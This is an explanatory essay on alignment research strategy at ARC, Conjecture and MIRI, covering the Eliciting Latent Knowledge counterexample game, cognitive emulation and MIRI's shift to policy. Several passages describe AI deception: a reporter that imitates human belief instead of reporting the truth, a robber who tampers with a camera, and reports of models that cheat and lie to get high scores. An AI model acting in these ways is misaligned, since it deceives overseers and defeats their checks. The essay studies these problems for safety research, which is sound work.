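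The breaker replied with a counterexample, a reporter that makes the best possible use of human concepts. It checks all one hundred weaknesses and so catches every trick a human operator could devise. It performs as well as the direct translator in training, but fails later when a more capable AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human concept covers.

The builder then proposed using AI assistants to help people do science faster, until people had concepts for whatever the predictor had learned. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that amplification and similar methods could make these assistants honest. Their counterexample was that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow, just as training a network to predict the shapes of proteins may take much less computation than training one to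 explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that used only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers might not adopt one that needed much more. Within that limit, people might remain unable to understand some of what the predictor knew.

### Penalties on the reporter

Since better data did not seem to be enough, ARC looked for a structural difference between the two reporters. Training can minimize L(r) + R(r), where L(r) measures the errors of a reporter r on the training questions and R(r) is a penalty for some undesirable feature of its design. If neither reporter makes errors, L is the same for both, and training favors the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

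One obvious proposal was to penalize complexity, since a human simulator needs a whole model of human thought, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. To count the people in a room, a translator may have to convert fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into solid bodies before it gets to people. For a large enough predictor, the dictionary becomes more complex than the human model, so the penalty then favors the dishonest human simulator.

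A penalty on computation time looked more promising. The human simulator must reason through the human's whole model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables may also be slow, but the translator can still save effort by reusing the predictor's work. The breaker answered that the human simulator might never face hard reasoning during training. If every training question is easy to work out in human terms, the simulator's running time stays the same as the predictor grows, and the translator's may eventually exceed it. Very hard questions need not help either, since both reporters may fail to answer them. For example, neither could work out the contents of an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions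 would make the direct translator faster than the human simulator, and they left this idea open.

They also tried to exploit the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates where the diamond is before it calculates what the camera will show, so the builder could penalize a reporter for relying on late results, such as the finished footage, and for redoing the predictor's work. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict human belief will therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

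Another proposal was to question the reporter about many similar situations and penalize suspicious patterns. If two attempts at theft are almost identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that mentions only the visible one is probably imitating human judgment. A dishonest reporter could respond by telling stories that are consistent across every situation people think to compare, and this might take less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight". Some of ARC's other proposals failed for a reason that looked hard to escape, but this one, like the penalty on computation time, failed only if the breaker had guessed correctly which reporter would need less computation.

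### The 2022 prize contest

In January 2022, ARC invited anyone to propose training methods for ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described so far, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. A proposal could win up to $50,000 if it contained a promising idea that ARC had not considered, or if ARC needed a new idea to defeat it.

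Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest* that the contest was mostly meant to find potential researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC would also have paid Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not been on its board.

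ARC had received 197 proposals by the deadline in February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the maximum ARC had offered.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations. Honest answers should carry more information about the predictor than guesses at what people would believe. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could pass information in code, for example through its choice of words. Some entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter could then encode information in its answers about facts that no observation settles, such as what is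 happening on the far side of the moon. Asking only relevant questions would easily rule out that example, but ARC thought that situations involving tampering would always leave some facts unsettled. ARC treated this as an additional pessimistic assumption about the world, so these entrants won prizes.

Sam Marks won a prize for the idea that training could penalize a reporter whose answers change suddenly between similar situations. Suppose a robber commits ten thefts, raising a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of video and nobody can see it. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth thefts almost identically, while a human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth. The penalty would need a way to measure how similar two situations are. ARC imagined a predictor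 that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could also change suddenly.

ARC said that the number and quality of the entries surprised it, and that several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples it had not seen. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. This convergence suggests that ARC had not overlooked an easy answer, but the evidence is weak because the entrants had read ARC's account of the problem and had only a few weeks to think about it.

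### What a counterexample can decide

The procedure rejects proposals quickly. It also leaves a public record, which MIRI's private program did not. Anyone who thinks ARC rejected the penalty on computation time too soon can read the argument and try to repair the proposal.

A rejection shows that a method could fail in some conceivable world, but not how likely it is to fail in the real one. The breaker's world also became more specific as the game went on. A contest entry had to work when the predictor was enormous, its concepts were alien, honest translation was slow, imitating people was quick, and successful tampering left no trace. Each condition may be plausible, but all of them together are less likely than any one alone. ARC let entrants argue that some of the conditions contradicted each other, but not that the combination was improbable, because it wanted a method that works in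 the worst case.

A counterexample defeats only one method or family of methods, so the procedure is much less useful for deciding whether the problem has a solution at all. Christiano hoped that repeated failures would eventually lead to a single hard case that seemed to defeat every approach, and he counted finding one as a kind of success. He noted that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why none is available, but conceded that worst-case alignment is stated far less precisely than most such problems. Showing that no method could exist would require a proof, because a case that defeated every method ARC could think of would show only the limits of ARC's ideas.

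Without a clear stopping point, the same run of failures can support opposite conclusions about the research bet. By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had rejected every proposal they described but had become more hopeful. They had first thought that the core difficulty was finding any measure that favored the direct translator. Several of their penalties now seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. A skeptic could reply that ARC found another obstacle whenever it removed one, and nothing in the procedure shows who is right.

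ARC did write down some forecasts. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance that major progress within a year would change ARC's picture of the problem. ARC also predicted in the report that it would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The date made this prediction more definite than Soares's hope for "more exciting results" at MIRI. But either kind of progress would have fulfilled it, so it would have failed only if ARC had learned very little by then.

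### The objection that worst-case tests are too strict

Many machine-learning researchers doubted that this kind of theory would help with real systems. Training a reporter on easy questions might make it honest on hard ones, and ARC had never shown that it wouldn't. ARC told contestants that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", so it could reject a good method because of a situation that never arises. Christiano also accepted that the reasoning in real networks will be much messier than the Bayes nets in his stories.

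ARC's main reply was that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after they surpass people, and if progress is rapid, nobody may have time to invent another. Experiments might give little warning, because the systems available at the time were too weak to show the problem. ARC therefore wanted to find the difficulties before they appeared. It also argued that a network's complexity is unlikely to make a flawed method work, since Christiano knew of no alignment method that worked because a network was complicated. ARC thought a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably also fail on a system that combines simple reasoning with much else.

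The argument about timing is strong if AI abilities rise quickly and alignment methods fail without warning. If methods weaken gradually and visibly, developers can repair them as they go, and applying the worst-case standard mostly means discarding useful tools. Christiano did not claim to know which would happen. He gave about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered, and he wanted theoretical and empirical research to continue at the same time. ARC also considered its failed proposals useful in practice, because they would give developers methods to try and warning signs to measure if simpler training stopped producing honest answers.

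### A new route to ELK in late 2022

During 2022 ARC gave up on simple penalties and turned to heuristic explanations. It hoped these would reveal whether a predictor expects to see the diamond for the usual reason (the diamond is there) or for some other reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents this as a strategy for ELK and begins with the same diamond and cameras. By then ARC had spent much of the year working out what counts as an explanation, and this work took up about a third of its research.

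ARC therefore did not see the change as abandoning ELK. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called the new approach ARC's current plan for solving the problem. ARC had dropped a family of methods but kept the aim, as its procedure recommends when every known algorithm looks doomed. It had hoped the game would eventually produce either a method that survived on paper or a case that seemed to make the problem impossible, but it had found neither.

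Along with the new plan, ARC wrote that it should change how it does research if a decisive solution to alignment were clearly impossible, and that it would then have a strong reason to move toward experiments. ARC was still far from settling whether such a solution was possible. The plan required an efficient way to find explanations for a network's behavior, and ARC had neither a strong argument that one exists in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

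## 2022 to 2026: Conjecture replaces its first research program

Conjecture started work in March 2022, just after ARC closed its contest. Unlike ARC, which was working on one problem and had a procedure for rejecting answers to it, Conjecture began with several problems and no stated test for giving any of them up. The Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page lists Conjecture's initial directions as mechanistic interpretability, new ways of reasoning about language models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The company also ran Refine, an incubator where it hoped independent researchers would develop radically different agendas.

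### A new unit for reading neural networks

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes interpretability much harder. If the same neuron responds to cats and to cars, a researcher who sees it active can't tell which the network has detected. Conjecture's interpretability team suggested that the neuron might be the wrong unit to study, and proposed the polytope, a flat-sided region in the space of a network's possible inputs.

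A very small network shows where these regions come from. Many networks use neurons that add up their weighted inputs, pass on the total if it is positive, and otherwise output zero. Suppose a network takes in two numbers, a and b, and has two such neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)  
h₂ = max(0, b − a)  
output = h₁ + h₂

When a is larger, only the first neuron is active and the output is a − b. When b is larger, only the second is active and the output is b − a. The network therefore computes the distance between the two numbers, which is not a linear function, but it uses a linear formula in each of its two polytopes, the regions on either side of the line a = b.

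In larger networks of this type, too, all inputs in the same polytope switch the same neurons on and off, so they share one formula, output = Wx + c, where x is the input and W and c contain fixed numbers. A neuron's activity alone does not determine its effect on the output, because that effect also depends on which later neurons are on. The polytope specifies which neurons are on throughout the network, so it is reasonable to hope that inputs in the same polytope also have similar meanings. Conjecture (2022) reported that polysemanticity was lower in polytopes than in neurons.

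The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every added neuron, so nobody could read through a list of a large network's polytopes. In November 2022, Conjecture concluded that the practical value of the polytope work was "negligible". It judged interpretability results by their affordances, meaning the concrete things researchers could do with a result that they could not do before, and the polytope work had produced none. The team had also spent too long polishing the paper. Conjecture also criticized another of the team's posts, on how a capable AI might get around interpretability methods, for clarifying a concept without solving a technical problem.

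Affordances are a better test than the "woah, that really works" standard in the same retrospective, since an outsider can ask whether anybody now interprets networks differently because of a result. But the test favors work that proves useful quickly. Soon after Conjecture judged its interpretability work in the retrospective, the team published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, another response to polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders became the most widely used idea from that work. Much of the field later took them up, and Google DeepMind eventually tested them.

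### Simulators and Refine

Conjecture's best-known work on language models was "Simulators", a post written under the pseudonym janus. Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues. "Simulators" argued that such a model is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with its own goals. The model may continue the opening of a medical consultation as a careful doctor, and the opening of a scam as a swindler. These characters, called simulacra in the post, can have goals even if the model does not. On this view, alignment researchers should ask which characters a model will produce and whether further training could turn it into a single, more persistent agent.

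The post was popular, and Conjecture hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions, but experienced researchers who already had their own ways of thinking about these models did not find it helpful. In hindsight, Conjecture thought short bursts of research aimed at specific disagreements would have been better than putting months of work into one main output. It was also unsatisfied with its work on epistemology, which had helped the company plan its strategy but had mostly described the hard part of alignment without making it easier.

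Most of Refine's five participants said the main benefit was immersion in the field and a better understanding of what makes alignment hard. Conjecture therefore considered it more successful at training people than at producing research, and decided not to run it again in the foreseeable future. Adam Shimi, who ran the incubator, published his own post-mortem and moved on to other projects. A single group of five is a small test of whether incubators can produce new research agendas, though it took few resources to run.

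### What the retrospective changed

Conjecture counted some of its work as successful. Its engineers had built software for running and studying large language models that it considered comparable to that of many large industry laboratories. Its administration was stable enough to provide a financial home for two training programs in London, MATS and ARENA. Conjecture considered both achievements useful for alignment research but not progress on alignment itself. It had also made its secrecy policy binding on every employee and published it, hoping other organizations would adopt something similar, but none had publicly done so.

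Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) also posted the retrospective on the Alignment Forum. Ben Pace praised them there for distinguishing "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment".

In the retrospective, Conjecture planned to concentrate on one agenda but did not yet announce a new direction. It expected the agenda to combine interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and tools for researchers, which was largely what it was already doing. It also replaced long projects with much faster cycles. Conjecture said that its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six.

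Three months later Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its primary safety proposal. The announcement did not mention the first program or explain why Conjecture no longer planned to pursue a combined version of it. The reasons Conjecture gave in November explain why it was dissatisfied with its research, but not why it chose this replacement.

### What Conjecture proposed to build

Conjecture started from the observation that AI developers can make systems more capable without understanding them better. It called computation that works for unknown reasons "Magic". Users of the language model GPT-3, for example, were still discovering new abilities long after its release. If developers cannot predict what a system will be able to do, they may not notice when it becomes dangerous.

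Conjecture intended cognitive emulation to keep Magic to a minimum. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The plan was to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, not to simulate neurons or copy a brain. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided it did what a human thinker would do and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Some Magic would remain, but the builders would keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which makes programmers label any code that lacks the usual protections against memory errors.

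Suppose a company wants to know whether a contract allows it to cancel an order. A large language model can read the contract and answer, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. A cognitive emulation might use one small model to find the cancellation clause, ordinary code to compare the dates, and another small model to write the reply. A person could read each step's output and trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

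The whole system would also stay within roughly human abilities. Conjecture thought this would make it safer because people have long experience of how humans behave and fail, and because laws and institutions rest on the unstated assumption that nobody is far more capable than a human. A design would qualify if its emulations could replace the people in any arrangement that relies on them without greatly changing how the arrangement works. Conjecture also expected that builders could direct such a system to many different tasks, as people can direct themselves to almost anything, while leaving out most human emotions and desires.

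Conjecture hoped that careful users would speed up research on the harder problem of aligning superhuman AI with these bounded systems. It did not claim that the systems would be fully aligned AIs that people could leave unsupervised, and it accepted that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

Short timelines made this plan hard to defend. In November Conjecture had judged itself by the need to solve alignment on short timelines, faster than science normally moves. In February it chose a path to AGI that it acknowledged was slower, yet it hoped to end the period of greatest danger before anyone deployed the first AGI. These positions are consistent only if bounded systems become useful well before they match the strongest black-box systems, or if something slows other developers.

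In a footnote, Conjecture illustrated the drawbacks of its approach with a discouraging comparison between two chess programs. Deep Blue required a lot of specialized human work, while AlphaZero was simpler in some sense and much stronger. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which is much closer to the approach Conjecture wanted to avoid.

### Objections to cognitive emulation

Many readers couldn't tell what Conjecture would do. One commenter on Conjecture's LessWrong post wrote that if people knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) asked for the building blocks of such a system, past examples of powerful systems that people could understand, and one experiment that would belong to the agenda. Leahy answered that the company was collecting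 questions and planned a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Another reader later asked in the same thread whether Conjecture still intended to write it.

An experiment would have been especially informative because human reasoning may itself depend heavily on Magic. One amateur chess player wrote that he looked only a few moves ahead and relied mostly on an opaque sense of which positions were good. He thought AlphaZero played in much the same way. If he was right, a system that was good at chess for human reasons would have to contain something like the black box that Conjecture wanted to remove. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that much human intuition counts as Magic. It could still hope to confine the intuition to small components, but nobody had shown that they would be small enough to understand.

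Critics also objected that even if each emulation stayed within the human range, which people know how to manage, a group of them might not. A computer can run many copies of a program, and can run each one faster than a person thinks. A thousand emulations working at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of human thinking in one year, and people would not know how to manage such a group. A single emulation running at human speed would be manageable but little more useful than a new employee, and one more employee is unlikely to solve alignment. Conjecture needed systems that could greatly accelerate alignment research while ordinary institutions could still control them, and it did not show that any such systems exist.

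A partial answer is that developers could inspect an emulation's components, edit them, reset its memory and run it through thousands of test situations, none of which they could do with a person. This might make a group of emulations easier to control than an equally capable group of humans. It might also help developers tell whether a system lacks an ability or has it and uses it for the wrong purpose, so that they could fix problems one at a time. But these advantages depend on the design. As another commenter noted, dividing an AI into parts does not by itself make it understandable, and the builder of a particular system would have to show that it was.

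Wei Dai questioned whether staying within human abilities was safe. Conjecture had written that people know a lot about building systems that are broadly beneficial and safe within that range. Wei Dai replied that people have not learned to build corporations whose leaders behave responsibly, and that even organizations founded to make AGI safe were racing to build it. Conjecture made a weaker claim in a footnote to its post, that people are far more familiar with the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well, or at least does only acceptable damage. That claim is reasonable for ordinary institutions, but harder to defend for a technology that could change how much damage one group can do.

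Even some readers who liked the idea worried that there was too little time to carry it out. One had considered a similar project while expecting AGI in about twenty years, but by 2023 expected it in less than five and thought the work would take ten to fifteen. They estimated that finishing in two or three years would require hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. This may be too high, because they based it partly on the difficulty of modelling the brain, which Conjecture did not intend to do. A defender noted that a rival to the Human Genome Project had started years later, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. The comparison supports Conjecture's proposal only if Conjecture had a faster method, and it did not describe one.

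Secrecy made all these objections harder to settle. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023) argued that outsiders would have to take any safety claims on trust, as they do with black-box models. If Conjecture succeeded, other developers might also copy the architecture without its limits.

### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They judged that all its public research combined would fall short of an academic workshop paper, because the posts did not state their assumptions clearly and supported general claims with selected examples. They found "Simulators" valuable, particularly for newcomers, but thought that most researchers in the area already thought along similar lines and that the post's bolder claims had no rigorous support. They also disagreed with Conjecture's view that it had spent too much effort making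 its research polished and legible, as they found many of the posts hard to understand.

The critics had less to say about cognitive emulation because so little about it was public. They thought it looked extremely difficult, and they suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers if it could not publish them. They also thought the company had grown too fast. It had at least 22 employees before it had found a promising direction, and they expected it to want further major changes of plan in the next few years, which a large staff would make harder.

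Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It objected that the critics had focused on plans it had since dropped, and it described its willingness to change strategy as a strength. It offered to debate its strategy and research in public. The critics replied that they could not examine the current plan in depth because Conjecture had published so little about it.

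One commenter defended the first program on different grounds, arguing that a team looking for a rare large success should expect most of its attempts to produce little, so judging it by its average output would push researchers toward safe, minor projects. According to the commenter, the team was unhappy with the speed and quality of the polytope work and switched to research sprints of about two weeks, writing up preliminary results and moving on whenever an idea seemed unpromising.

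The critics supported this kind of research in principle, but asked how anyone could evaluate such a team except by its output. Conjecture could have partly answered them by stating in advance what a sprint had to find for the team to continue. Without this, outsiders could not easily tell whether the team was abandoning bad ideas quickly or abandoning ideas before testing them properly. The interim report on sparse autoencoders shows that the second was a real possibility, although Google DeepMind's later disappointment with the technique makes Conjecture's decision to move on look better than it did at first.

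Conjecture replied that anyone who wanted to slow the AI race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. If governments imposed one, cognitive emulation would not have to compete with the most powerful black-box systems, and there might be time for ten years of engineering. Without a ban, the objection about time was close to decisive. Much of the bet therefore depended on political events that Conjecture's experiments could not bring about.

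### From cognitive emulation to cognitive software

Conjecture had started building products in late 2022, partly because it did not think alignment funders could support its growth. An early product, Verbalize, turned speech into text. By the end of 2024, the company presented its research and products as parts of one project, which it called cognitive software.

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) defined a cognitive program as anything a person could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to carry out reasonably well. They wanted engineers to develop, test and maintain such programs like other software. To show what was wrong with current practice, they retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose code was so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests for days and then fixing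 thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's engineers could at least test one piece of code in isolation, whereas nobody knows how to divide a neural network into pieces and test each one. Fixing a model's behavior on one evaluation often breaks it on another, and nobody can predict when.

This restates the 2023 argument about Magic in software engineering terms. The roadmap's definition of the goal is easier to test, because a customer can see whether a program reliably does an intern's task. But a reliable program would be weak evidence for the original bet, Conjecture's 2023 claim that it could keep a powerful general system within human limits. A tool that automates office work may be reliable simply because its task is narrow.

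The public demonstrations were narrower still. In December 2024 Conjecture published instructions for using its product Tactics to write a simple text-based game and to build a copy of Infinite Craft, a game in which players combine words to make new ones. Neither example tested whether a system reasoned as humans do, or whether its builders could predict the limits of its abilities.

Conjecture continued to present cognitive emulation on its website as its alternative to training one superintelligent model and giving it access to tools. It described training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly inside larger systems, and automating real workflows before moving on to harder ones. On the same page, it said transformative AI might arrive within a decade. Conjecture does not appear to have publicly demonstrated a system that met the conditions it set in 2023,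 such as the test of replacing people with emulations.

Conjecture appears never to have declared cognitive emulation a failure, or to have reviewed it as it did its first program. When Leahy announced in March 2026 that the company was closing, it had pursued the idea for three years, about four times as long as its first program. The closure ended that work, but a company can close for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. Anyone who wanted to try cognitive emulation again would have the 2023 design principles and the 2024 argument about software, but no published experiment showing which parts of the plan had worked.

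## 2021 to 2026: MIRI puts policy ahead of alignment research

MIRI said in December 2020 that its 2017 research directions had largely failed. Unlike Conjecture, which announced a replacement for its first program within three months, MIRI spent the next two years looking for one and did not find a line of technical research that its leaders wanted to bet on. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments to stop the development of AI smarter than humans.

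### The search of 2021 and 2022

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, described the search in its January 2024 strategy update. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size, gave smaller-scale support to the research it had begun in 2017, and explored some other ideas. It also helped set up a shared office for other organizations working on AI risk, such as Redwood Research, and often referred applicants who did not fit MIRI's unusual needs to Redwood.

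None of these projects became a new core research bet. MIRI's leaders spent much of the period debating other alignment researchers and publishing their own view of the problem. They argued that humanity knew far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than it would need to, and that no one, including MIRI, had made much progress. They thought other groups mostly worked on questions unrelated to the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

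In a later interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares explained what he thinks other groups miss. Training an AI system on hundreds of millions of difficult problems strengthens whatever behavior helps solve them, including cheating and gathering resources. Soares thinks today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once a system could succeed, researchers would not get a second chance after a mistake. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

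ARC had judged its proposals by the worst case for a similar reason, but it kept looking for a method that would pass. Other researchers also cannot easily answer Soares's argument with results, because any method that works on a current system could still fail on a later one.

### The reasoning of January 2024

Bourgon did not number the steps of his argument, but it has five premises:

1. AI systems smarter than humans may be only a few years away.
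2. If developers build them before anyone knows how to align them, humanity will very likely go extinct.
3. Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time.
4. Governments could gain time by agreeing on an international halt and enforcing it.
5. Since the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers have taken the danger more seriously, so a halt has become less unlikely.

He concluded that policy and communications should probably come ahead of research. Communications mattered mainly because it could make the policy possible.

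Bourgon supported the first premise with a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher expected it to take 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that AGI would need few or no new algorithms.

The evidence for the fifth premise came from the public reaction in 2023. Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *TIME*, and many non-technical readers responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the participants, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday was.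 If governments would not agree to a moratorium yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. His conclusion depends on comparing these small probabilities, but he gave no numbers for them. Until shortly before, MIRI had placed more hope in alignment research because the obstacles to an international agreement seemed so obvious. Then its hope for research fell while its hope for communications rose, and Bourgon did not say which change mattered more.

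Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, recorded her dissent in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought its greater long-term advantage was in research. She wanted more experimental researchers and more technical work on safety standards, addressed to government scientists and decision makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. MIRI followed part of her advice that spring, when it started a technical research team on AI governance with Thiergart as one of its first two members. But MIRI's main objective, according to its May 2024 communications strategy, was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

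### Whether MIRI failed and whether the field is too slow

In December 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The claim about MIRI's own research needs different evidence from the claim about the larger field.

The claim about MIRI has good support, since the two people who led the 2017 program gave up on it, but it does not apply equally to everything MIRI did. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view of several past projects rated agent foundations a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been the end of the 2017 program or something that followed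 it.

MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether the rest of the field will fail. MIRI had tried to find an alternative to gradient descent, while most other groups study the networks that gradient descent produces. Its failure would be strong evidence against other methods only if MIRI failed because the subject itself was too hard, and Soares did not know whether it was.

The claim about the field therefore rests mainly on MIRI's low opinion of other groups' work and on its short timelines. Showing that a field is too slow requires comparing the time it has left with the time it needs. Respondents to the 2023 poll estimated the time left. Bourgon did not estimate the time needed, which would be hard to do for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

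One reader of the update thought a solution within ten years was still possible. The reader estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein abandoned that idea. MIRI might likewise have mistaken the limits of its own concepts for the limits of the subject. The comparison shows that a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough, but it gives no reason to expect one in time.

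Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to advance, whether or not the progress was real. A commenter who answered for MIRI thought it should state its view anyway. The commenter accepted that if real progress turned out to be easier than MIRI had claimed, people should trust it less on other subjects. The commenter would also have been much less eager for government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. MIRI's change of strategy thus depends on this claim about the whole field, because if only its own research had failed, it could have supported another group's.

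### The case that existing methods may be enough

Some people think today's training methods give researchers an advantage that MIRI has not taken seriously. The most capable AI systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, so they may be easier to align than the hand-coded systems Yudkowsky described in 2008. Clara Collier made this case in the magazine *Asterisk*, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She objected that the technology had changed completely while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same.

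Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered that the conclusions never depended on the technology. He argued that any system able to end wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, because such a system is far easier to build without concern for human welfare than with it. He thought modern training made the problem worse, since developers grow these systems without understanding them, and he said the book's online supplement addressed Collier's point about human writing. His reply explains why MIRI did not change its mind when neural networks became dominant. But a general argument about all powerful systems cannot settle whether human writing makes good values easier to instill, because that depends on how particular networks learn.

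Christiano's position is between the two. He thinks existing methods are more likely than not to hold up until AI is broadly superhuman, but he worries about how developers use them. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and he thought no proposed fix was yet reliable. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and thought they should probably slow down now.

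Christiano's view shows that a substantial chance of alignment failing is enough to justify slowing down, even without MIRI's pessimism about the whole field. MIRI needs that pessimism to justify ranking alignment research below policy, because research with a fair chance of working would deserve effort with or without a halt.

Events in September 2026 gave MIRI's claim some further support. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead shared his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear way to align superintelligent systems. This confirms that the problem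 is unsolved, but not that it will remain unsolved for too long.

If MIRI is wrong about the field, campaigning only for a halt could do harm. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, summarizes a similar argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome lies in companies doing alignment well without one. Campaigners who urge worried employees to quit may make that less likely. thezvi disagrees with him, but thinks their practical differences are smaller than they look. Alexander was objecting to the demand that companies and countries stop unilaterally. His objection only partly applies to MIRI, which mainly seeks an international agreement.

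### The end of the agent foundations team

In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment programs and expand its research team. That spring, Stewart, who edited MIRI's newsletter, also wrote that the institute still supported various technical research programs. On June 14, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

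MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would give significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI still praised the quality of the research. Its senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship. Demski wrote that this decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

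Some readers of the newsletter thought the decision was inconsistent with MIRI's new strategy. They saw a halt as valuable because people could use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring research on a problem that people would still have to solve. One argued that MIRI should maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress during it, since a year's delay achieves little if nobody learns anything in that year. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it was good that the work existed. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

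A footnote to the January update suggests a fuller answer. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. On this view, a halt could be worthwhile even if today's researchers made no progress. But one of the readers pointed out that those smarter people would presumably also benefit from earlier work on the problem.

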